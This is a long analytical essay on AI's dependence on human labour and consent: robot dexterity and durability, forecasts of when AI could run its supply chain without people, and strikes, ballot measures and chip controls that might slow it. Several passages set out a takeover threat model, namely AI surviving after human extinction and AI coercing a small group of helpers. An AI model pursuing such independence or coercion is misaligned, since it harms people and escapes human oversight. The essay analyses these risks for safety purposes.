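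Data on the time between failures are hard to compare. Figure's newer model walked on a treadmill for nine days and took 1.2 million steps (Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026)). The company set up the test to find faults that short demonstrations miss, but the robot was connected to a power cable, and walking puts little strain on its hands. At Agility Robotics, another American maker, some robots began to fall over when they crouched, but only after thousands of steps, because a circuit board in the leg had gradually bent and disconnected a cable. Musk has said Optimus can't be allowed to break after a month, and Báo Mới's *Robot hình người của Elon Musk chốt ngày xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that the robot's design is still changing partly for that reason.

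### Hands or software?

Roboticists disagree about why robots are still so bad at manual work. Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the main problem is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a person took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long with numb fingertips.

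Figure and Tesla train their robots largely on videos of people working. Brooks thinks these videos leave out the most important information, because they show how hands move but not what they feel. AI learned to handle speech and images after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and transmit them, and nobody has done the same for touch. Robot hands with jointed fingers are also too weak and fragile for most industrial work. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

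Robots soon did better without a sense of touch than many experts had expected. In the same month, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, partly because they seemed to need force sensing or many-fingered hands. Three months later, the startup Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with cameras and simple pincers, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A camera near the gripper let the robot judge force by watching objects bend or squash. Holson admitted he had been "wrong on all those counts" (Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*).

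The robot's general training mattered a great deal. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company started with a model trained on many kinds of robot task, then added less than nine hours of practice data for most of the challenges. A version without the general robot training completed none of the challenges. But the full version succeeded only 52% of the time on average and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost every task. Holson warns that it might also fail with a different sock or different lighting.

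Remote control helps show whether hardware or software is holding a robot back. If a robot can do a job when a person steers it but not by itself, its hardware is good enough for that job and its software isn't. Tesla's robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under remote control, and Understanding AI takes this as evidence that the hardware was ahead of the software. But hardware did stop Physical Intelligence on two of the hardest challenges, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

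Software seems to be the main limit on robots doing simple handling, but how much of a skilled trade they can learn may depend on better hands and touch. A robot can load metal parts by sight, but an electrician or equipment technician often has to feel whether a connector has locked into place behind a panel. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity.

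Robot software is improving fast. In August 2026, the startup Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Skild AI soon followed with a model that learns tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. Larger fleets would also help, since every robot at work can collect training data. One robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather data faster than YouTube adds videos. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

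Such a robot would still depend on human labour, because people would have to make its motors, magnets, batteries and chips, or build other robots that could. Brooks has also observed that robots rarely go into real use within ten years of their first laboratory demonstration. Waymo's driverless cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Much better AI could shorten the software part of that delay, but engineers would still need time to find out whether a cable survives three years of bending, unless a faster test gave reliable results.

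### Microscopic machines

AI might avoid most of these problems if it could design very small machines that copied themselves. Davidson and Hadshar point out that small things can usually reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks. If such machines could build with common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, they would not need rare-earth magnets or parts from thousands of suppliers.

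This is speculative. Living things show that fast self-copying is possible, but fruit flies make only more fruit flies, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that the flies may be unable to follow arbitrary instructions. Nobody has built a microscopic machine that can both copy itself and make a wide range of other products. A superintelligent AI might need far fewer experiments than people to design such a machine, but nobody knows how many. Until the first one worked, the AI would depend on laboratories, instruments and chips from the existing supply chain.

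## How many people would AI need to keep running and growing?

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asks when AI could run its whole supply chain without people. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after everyone on Earth suddenly died. The term covers the AI systems together with their chips, factories and power stations, and the robots that would run them.

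Cotra chose this drastic test partly because people disagree about whether "artificial general intelligence" already exists, while hardly anyone could claim that self-sufficient AI does. The test also matters for the risk of human extinction, since AI that killed everyone before passing it would soon stop running. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches the same result with a mathematical model. As the human population shrinks, so does its capacity to repair AI, which leaves the AI more vulnerable to shocks. This dependence protects people until AI can restore itself well enough.

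### What self-sufficiency would take

To keep running without people, AI would have to operate robots that maintained the power stations, grid and data centres and replaced worn parts. To multiply, it could at first make its software more efficient so that more copies fit on its existing chips. Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out. After that, robots would have to do every job from mining quartz to building data centres and power stations.

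To grow indefinitely, AI would also need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks this would require science far beyond what people have discovered. This is a very high bar, because AI that could run every mine and fab for fifty years would still not meet it if a shortage then stopped its growth. Those fifty years would matter much more for the pace of AI self-improvement than the failure that followed.

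The definition requires that AI already be deployed to do the work, not just be capable of it. Suppose AI could run a power station through robots, but power companies still employed people to do it. If those people died, the robots needed to replace them might not exist, or might be in the wrong place. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage, because she expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If some suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over that part of the work.

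Adopting AI within a couple of years is plausible for software companies but optimistic for the rest of the chain. Cotra points out that AI is not heavily regulated, but electricity supply is. *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the path from ability to use into four stages: models improve, companies build products on them, people start using the products, and organisations change to suit them. Even programmers, who adopted AI early, had to learn which ways of working with it produced reliable software. A mining company would have to buy robots and then learn how to work with them reliably.

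In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5% chance of existing by the end of 2026. In the 2026 scenario, AI would surpass the best human experts and then work out how to survive with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers were making each year, plus any other machines it could repurpose.

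### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, divides the range between needing everyone and needing no one by how much output an industry would lose if its people disappeared. In every major industry, that loss has always been total. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but those machines would stand idle without people.

AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when the industry could still produce something without people, even if output fell by 99%. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. Farms would lose well over 90% of their output without machines, but farm machinery has not reached adequacy because they would lose all of it without people. AI reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. This has already happened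 in chess, where adding a person to a computer's team adds expense without improving its play.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, equipment makers and power stations. The parity dates below are her medians, as reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
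|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, and possibly already | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of research parity | After production parity |

In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of them might make slow progress over several years. No company would hand over its research to AI that was barely adequate, so AI could become adequate without anyone noticing.

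AI's share of the work has kept rising since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to letting AI do all the work in AI research other than deciding what to do. By November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) tentatively extrapolates that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, which fits Cotra's date for adequacy.

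Neither figure shows what would happen if the researchers left. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers gives a better idea of how far coding agents are from parity with them. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months, whereas at parity they would give up all of them. A team would presumably give up its least useful members first, so the remaining 60% may be harder to replace than the percentage suggests.

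AI production is much further from adequacy, because chip production would stop without people if even one essential job still needed them. Adequacy, Cotra's first threshold, would also fall short of self-sufficiency. An automated industry that made one chip for every ten that failed would be adequate, but the AI population would gradually die out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. They may help to make other robots, but their population can't sustain itself until they make more robots than are lost. Even then, it may level off instead of growing without limit.

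Cotra expects production to follow research quickly. AI that had improved itself to the point of research supremacy would learn mining, electrical engineering or chipmaking from far less data than present systems need. The main remaining tasks would be installing it everywhere and making enough robots.

On Cotra's dates, research supremacy would come in about early 2031, only 18 months before production parity. Building a fab takes about 19 months even in Taiwan, so the timetable works only if AI takes over existing plants and manufacturers have already made most of the robots by then. Redwood Research's median dates for research parity and production parity are nearly four years apart, in early 2031 and late 2034, though its definition of production parity also requires AI to be as important as people in winning wars. It adds that the typical wait between two milestones is shorter than the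 gap between their median dates, because each date allows for some very long delays. By that reasoning, Cotra's schedule looks even tighter.

### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra defended her ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes *Understanding AI*. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

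Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no breakthrough in hardware. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back.

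He has the same worry about humanoids. A human body can work for decades in many different environments, and a cut finger heals. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Davidson and Hadshar's hypothetical robot, which earns enough to buy a copy of itself in five months, would earn less than 5% of its cost in a week. If robots had to be replaced that often, they could never maintain their numbers. But if another robot could fit a new motor in an hour, weekly breakdowns would hardly matter, so ease of repair may matter more than durability.

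Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, factories will already be making them when AI learns to control them, and the remaining question is how many AI needs. Lee accepts that production is fairly predictable once a good design exists. He estimates that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

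Simple doubling would give a similar range. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double shipments every year, the total shipped will pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether the robots on sale today count as the prototype than about the speed of production. Epoch AI warns that present growth may not predict later growth well, because few buyers yet want humanoids for useful work.

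Lee also argues that the jobs AI would have to take over are scattered around the world. Workers climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile produces an essential material, someone has to work there. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* traces AI's supply chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies, each with its own suppliers. Automating every job separately would take a very long time.

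Cotra answers that nobody will have to develop a special robot for each job. Programmers once wrote a separate program for each intellectual task, such as chess, but language models learned to write code, answer history questions and hold conversations at about the same time. She expects general-purpose robots to learn physical jobs in the same way. If she is right, the scattered jobs will mostly affect how many robots AI needs. Otherwise, Lee's objection is very strong, because few companies would pay to develop a robot just for crawling under buildings.

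### If every chip worker vanished

In a thought experiment by Lee, everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Intelligent people would still lack that knowledge even if they had every textbook, and intelligent machines might too.

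TSMC moved its know-how to Arizona in a few years, but it did so by sending the people who had it. Its experience there therefore can't settle how many people AI would need to keep running and growing.

One of Cotra's two replies was that AI would already have learned the work from the people doing it, because companies would find it profitable to train AI that way. Lee asked why that would be profitable, when fabs have automated most routine tasks and replacing the remaining staff would save only a few thousand salaries. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC can't keep up with demand. That seems right for fabs, but Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive is weaker for an obscure supplier several steps back in the supply chain.

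Cotra also replied that AI may become good enough at learning in general to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. This would help a great deal, but each trial in a fab would still take about three months. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier debate with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by working inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can improve.

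Gradual automation would avoid much of this problem, because AI could learn while the experts were still there to correct it. Lee's thought experiment is strongest as an objection to the idea that AI could suddenly take over an industry it had never worked in.

Robot reliability and repair account for most of the gap between the two forecasts. Lee's median is 50 years, of which he allows 10 to 20 for mass production. That leaves roughly 30 to 40 years to develop a robot with the abilities, cost and durability of a human body. He wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years to run such robots, so software can't be the main delay in his forecast. Lost know-how might add decades, but AI could acquire it while engineers developed the robots.

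This reflects a disagreement over how much very intelligent AI would speed up that engineering. Cotra thinks AI far beyond human experts might quickly design better robots, or do without them by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. People who follow AI closely also disagree about when such AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

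Both debaters named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would expect it later if progress in general-purpose robotics stalled. By one count, humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which supports Cotra's view, but manufacturers publish little about repairs.

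### Cameras and earpieces

AI could stop needing human expertise long before it stops needing human physical labour. Cotra and Lee discussed running AI's supply chain with workers who would wear cameras and earpieces and take directions from AI. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suggested that a thousand people might be enough to sustain an AI population, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

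The two estimates are partly for different scenarios. Cotra, who now put her estimate in the thousands, explained that these people would work alongside millions of robots. They would do only the odd jobs that machines still couldn't, like workers who pick things up and put them down in a highly automated factory. Lee still thought thousands were too few, but he became less sure of his own figure and said it might be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

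Suppose the supply chain needs ten million workers and robots learn to do 99% of each job. If AI could combine the remaining work, 100,000 people could do it. Cutting that to 1,000 people would require robots to do 99.99% of each job. Lee objects that the remaining work can't be combined, because the last 1% of a job in Chile and the last 1% of a job in Taiwan need two different people. Automating almost all of each job might then hardly reduce the number of workers needed.

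Keeping one person on hand day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 1,000 people could cover fewer than 240 places. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers. Keeping one person on hand at each would take more than 21,000 workers, before counting any mines, power stations or fabs.

Thousands of people therefore looks too low for today's supply chain, but tens of millions may be too high if AI redesigned the chain to need less labour. AI could stockpile spare parts, send repair teams from site to site, or use simpler, less efficient machines. It could also stop making most consumer goods, though the workers would still need food, housing and medical care. Robots might provide these for a few thousand people, but tens of millions would need something like their own economy.

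The number of people needed depends only partly on the size of the AI population. A software fix benefits every copy, so *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats the benefit to each copy as the same however many there are. But twice as many servers need about twice as many repairs. A smaller AI population would therefore need fewer server technicians, though it would still need somebody who could adjust each kind of machine in a fab. Cotra has in mind an AI civilisation "of reasonable size", with millions of bodies. Lee draws his examples from the whole of a modern economy, with all its different products. Lee's number therefore depends mainly on the length of the supply chain, while Cotra's depends on how completely robots can run it.

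### Guesses at the total

The science fiction writer Charlie Stross made an older estimate, for people rather than AI. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his range of 100 million to a billion people to maintain the technology of the time without necessarily advancing it. Stross based the lower limit on the number of specialised trades and the upper limit on the combined populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people, according to the passage quoted in *The True Complexity of Civilization* (2011).

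| Estimate | People needed | What they would sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Technological civilisation around 2010 |
| Cotra, for 2026 | Tens of millions | The present AI population |
| Lee | Tens of millions, with wide uncertainty | A society in which AI directs human workers |
| Cotra, for the future | Thousands | AI with millions of robots |

These are all guesses. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* finds no reason to think a technological economy would need more than Stross's upper limit, and notes that Stross was thinking about space colonies. His upper limit also counts everyone, including children and pensioners, so the number of workers would be much lower.

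Spending on data centres offers a rough check on Cotra's figure for 2026. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $44 billion. If 60% of that eventually goes to workers in the supply chain, and they earn an average of $30,000 a year, each gigawatt takes a year's work from about 880,000 people. American developers planned to finish 12–16 GW in 2026, which would take 11–14 million people. They will probably finish less, but other countries are building too. NVIDIA's large profits bias the estimate upwards, and low wages in mines and assembly plants bias it downwards. Ten million or more is believable, though most of these people are expanding AI rather than keeping it running.

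Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how many people AI needs as that number shrinks. She argues that the number matters for safety because once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

### Staying on, growing and improving

A single figure can't cover everything AI might want people for, because staying on, growing and improving depend on different workers.

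| Aim | Who does the work today | What AI would need to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on for months | Power plant operators, line crews, fuel suppliers, data centre technicians | Robots that can make repairs in cramped and unfamiliar places |
| Staying on for decades | All of the above, plus enough of the chip industry to replace worn-out chips | Robots and know-how for every step from mine to server |
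| Growing | All of the above, plus builders and makers of new equipment | Enough robots to build faster than things wear out |
| Improving the software | Thousands of researchers and engineers, plus those who keep the chips running | Better research judgement |

Keeping AI running at its current size takes far less chip production than growing it. Computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so every 100 units in January become 330 by December. If chips last five years, about 20 of the original units wear out during the year, and the industry has to make 250 new ones, 230 for growth and 20 as replacements. Only the replacements are needed to keep AI at its January size, so chip production could fall by more than 90% without shrinking the AI population.

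The number of people needed would fall much less. A fab that makes a twelfth as many chips still needs people who understand each type of machine, and specialised suppliers to make parts for those machines. Stross's lower limit is based on the same idea, that a technology needs a minimum number of specialists however little it produces. AI could keep running for a few months without any chip workers, but to run for several decades it would need nearly every trade in the supply chain, though fewer people in each.

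AI would need more human labour to grow than to keep running, at least at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that growth will start fairly gradually, while people are still helping to build the first general-purpose robots, and then speed up.

The programmer and hardware maker geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, doubts that AI would speed up hardware production much, because in his experience human speed is usually not the limit. He gives examples from his company, comma, which makes a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a unit fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks by boat, and more intelligence wouldn't shorten the trip.

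Delays such as a three-week wait for a boat are a good argument against very fast growth, but they don't show that AI will go on needing people, because robots could wait too. Such delays do weaken the case for automating quickly, because a company gains less from replacing workers who aren't causing the delay.

Improving the software needs the fewest people, and AI is closest to replacing them. Cotra expects AI research to reach supremacy before AI production reaches even adequacy. For a time, AI would improve faster without human researchers, while its chips and electricity still depended on millions of other people. That period would last about a year on Cotra's dates, but it could last for decades if robots take as long as Lee expects.

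## Could people slow AI by withholding their work or consent?

AI development depends on millions of people, but they could slow it only if they refused together, AI companies could not replace them, and AI could not keep improving its software without them. One quartz miner quitting would not slow AI, because the mine would hire someone else. If every quartz miner quit, chipmakers would eventually run out of silicon, but AI could still improve its software on the chips it already had.

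People can withhold consent as well as work. A town can refuse permission for a data centre, and a government can refuse a licence to export chips. Such refusals don't depend on how much human labour AI needs, since a town could refuse a data centre even if robots would build it.

### Strikes at the memory makers

In May 2026, Samsung, the world's largest memory chipmaker, came close to the biggest strike in its history. Memory was already scarce, so customers could not easily have bought it elsewhere. The company's largest union wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses and no cap on individual bonuses.

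On April 23, many Samsung union members attended a protest and then skipped the overnight shift. CNA's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* reports the union's claim that memory output fell by 18% during that shift and that output from the foundry lines, which make chips designed by other companies, fell by 58%. Samsung declined to comment, and the union had a reason to exaggerate the losses.

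Automation may explain the difference. The foundry makes a wider range of products, so it is less automated and relies more on skilled staff, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감”*. If so, strikers will lose some of their power as fabs automate further. But Samsung had also offered foundry staff much smaller bonuses than memory staff, so a larger share of foundry staff may have stayed away from work.

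The union then called an 18-day strike from May 21. The threat alone disrupted production. Tech Times' *Samsung's 50,000-Worker Walkout Begins May 21* (2026) reports that Samsung began putting fewer new wafers into its fabs a week before the strike was due to start. A fab needs at least a week to stop cleanly, and a sudden stop ruins the wafers inside.

The state had ways to limit the strike. ARY News' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) describes a court order that required workers to protect materials and keep up safety work, with fines of about $72,000 a day for each of the two main unions. Over the 18 days planned, each union's fines would have come to about $1.3 million, which is little compared with the bonuses at stake. The labour minister had a stronger power, an arbitration order that bans industrial action for 30 days, longer than the strike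 was due to last.

Samsung and its unionised workers reached a deal, with the minister mediating, hours before the strike was due to start. Nearly 74% of the members who voted approved it, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal*. If profits match market forecasts, about 78,000 employees could each receive a bonus of roughly $370,000 for 2026, or $29 billion in all. For ten years, chip staff are to get 10.5% of their division's operating profit in shares and another 1.5% in cash, as long as the division meets its targets (The Standard's *Samsung workers approve bonus deal after big AI profits*).

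Samsung's workers had leverage, but they used it to get a larger share of the profits from AI. The deal also gives them a financial interest in the AI boom continuing.

Samsung's workers also struggled to stay united. About 18,000 people left the union over a settlement that paid some chip staff up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff (Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026)). By June the union had reportedly lost its majority status, and Fan expected this to weaken it in future negotiations (*Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (2026)).

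Workers at SK hynix, another large South Korean memory maker, also bargained over bonuses. They rejected the company's first offer by 25 votes out of 15,045, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix union members reject wage agreement in vote* (2026). Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that 57% accepted a revised offer of half cash and half shares in September, and that the talks ended without a strike.

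People outside the chip industry can also delay it. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted work at major fab construction sites (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Wet concrete sets within hours, so builders can't replace local drivers by importing it.

A strike would have to be long to slow AI much. Even if all of Samsung's memory production had stopped for 18 days, the company would have lost about 5% of a year's output, plus whatever it lost while shutting down and restarting. AI companies could probably have outbid phone and PC makers for much of the remaining memory.

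### How soon would AI companies notice?

Some refusals would stop chips that are already running, while others would only prevent new ones. The times in this table are rough estimates based on how long each kind of work takes.

| Who refuses | What stops | When AI companies would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators and line crews | Chips already running | Within days |
| AI researchers and engineers | Research decisions and approvals | Days to weeks |
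| Data centre technicians | Repairs | Weeks to months |
| Fab staff | New chips | Months, once stocks run out |
| ASML or its suppliers | New fab capacity | A year or more |
| Towns and states that refuse permits | New data centres | One to four years |

Power workers could stop the software loop fastest, but a general power strike would also cut off homes and hospitals. The government would face great pressure to end it, and the public might turn against the strikers. A strike at a gas plant that serves a single data centre would avoid this problem but affect only that site.

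AI researchers may be better placed to slow AI. There are only thousands of them at the leading companies, they can easily talk to one another, and few other people can do their jobs. But if one company's staff refused to work, its rivals could continue and might hire some of them. AI is also taking over research faster than any other work in the table, so researchers may be among the first to lose their leverage.

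### Towns that say no

In Abilene, Texas, the site of OpenAI's Stargate campus, people who resent the effects of the data-centre boom also have good reasons to work for it. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, says his electrician lost two lead workers and several helpers to better-paid work at the data centre. Lantrip doesn't blame them, because they have to "do good for their families" (KSAT, *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders' need for electricians*, 2026). Other residents have seen housing become a crisis and wonder when the promised benefits will arrive (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026). An electrician who turned down the job would lose the pay without bringing down rents, so residents who object have to act through politics.

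Many American voters withheld their consent to data centres on November 3, 2026. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Sunbury, Ohio, residents collected signatures for a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and it passed easily. The ban threatened a $2 billion campus planned by Amazon. Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. A Republican and a left-leaning independent created Conserve Ohio, which helped put bans on the ballot in 10 towns (Clark (2026), in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*).

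The measures are weaker than the results suggest. Several apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts or only for a limited time, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall below the limit. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* attributes their search to delays at larger sites. It also reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three projects. They total 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due by 2027. This count probably leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

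Developers can also go elsewhere, or build despite a refusal. American data centre capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, despite local opposition (The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026)). Brazoria County in Texas denied tax breaks to a developer that planned two 310-megawatt data centres with their own gas plants, but The Real Deal (2026) reports that the developer would probably build them anyway.

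### States have more power than towns

A state can close every site within its borders at once, so elections for governor may matter more than local votes. Of the 34 winners declared by early November, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or temporary halts (ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)). Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause construction until the legislature passes new rules. Texas, Georgia and Ohio together account for more than 40% of planned American capacity.

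Campaign promises don't always lead to effective limits. Texas's outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had already announced a halt to new permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Texas then shut down its automatic permit system (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). In Maine, the legislature voted to halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill (Common Dreams, *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*, 2026).

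AI companies are taking the threat seriously. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom* reports that senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to lower their expectations for 2027 data centre capacity the morning after the election. Anthropic had warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs. The venture capitalist Brad Gerstner estimated that 25–35% of the American capacity due in 2027 could be at risk. Most approved projects will continue, however, so the larger effect may come later.

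Even a loss on that scale would cause only a modest delay at first. Suppose half of the world's new AI compute in 2027 is due to be built in the United States, and 30% of that half is never built. If world compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold that year, it grows slightly less than threefold and ends the year about five weeks behind. Each further year with the same loss would add about another five weeks. The delay would be shorter if companies installed the chips in other countries, and much longer if other countries adopted similar limits.

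### The chip rule and Moonshot

National governments can refuse access to chips as well as land. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus had the equivalent of 510,000 H100s in May.

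The rule closes a gap in earlier controls. When the United States restricted sales of an NVIDIA chip made for China in April 2025, Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models in Southeast Asia, where they could legally rent better chips (The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025)). DeepSeek trained its models in China, on chips it had bought before the bans.

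Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is especially exposed to losing access to computing power abroad because it rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if it lost all that access, the time between major releases could grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about mid-2027.

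This is one unnamed person's account of what might happen, and some access may remain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get licences, which the US government will decide on case by case. Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe.

The chip rule is only one cause of the delay. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This has slowed Moonshot and its rival Z.AI, whose flagship model was already late. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. If so, better software made up for some of the missing hardware.

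Earlier chip controls limited Chinese companies' ability to run models more than their ability to train them. In 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 did well on international rankings but ran so slowly that the company acknowledged users' complaints in a post (Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*). A shortage of chips for running models would matter more for self-improvement than for ordinary products, because a company would need to run many copies of its model to use them as researchers.

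Export controls can therefore slow particular companies, but they don't necessarily slow AI as a whole. Chipmakers can't meet demand, so American companies may well buy the chips that Chinese ones can't use. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of the year, and a state-backed company reportedly plans to mass-produce lithography machines, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects it to be clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

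### Why most people will probably cooperate

Most of the people AI depends on never decide whether it should advance. A crane operator who unloads a transformer, or a chemist who checks the purity of a gas, often doesn't know which data centre their work will help to build. Each contributes so little that if they refused, they would lose their pay without noticeably slowing AI. AI companies can also pay well above the usual wage, as they do for electricians.

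Rivalry also discourages firms and governments from holding back. If one memory maker turned down AI customers, its competitors would take the orders. A country that limited its own AI companies might worry that another would overtake it, and the US chip rule shows how seriously the US government takes that contest. An agreement between countries could reduce this pressure, but each side would want to check that the other was keeping to it.

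Cooperation is most likely to fail where one organisation can stop a supply by itself. Millions of miners and builders would struggle to act together, but ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Carl Zeiss is the only maker of their optics. The Dutch cabinet could stop ASML's exports without a worldwide strike, and no other company could quickly take over its orders. But the Netherlands would lose much of the income of one of its largest companies and anger its allies.

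Permits have a similar advantage, because a majority of voters can impose a limit on everyone, including electricians who want to work on a banned data centre. In an exit poll by NBC News, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. But many of them objected to noise, water use or electricity bills, and might accept one in the desert or in another state. To slow AI, they would have to oppose data centres everywhere, as supporters of a national moratorium do.

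### Who holds power in each kind of explosion

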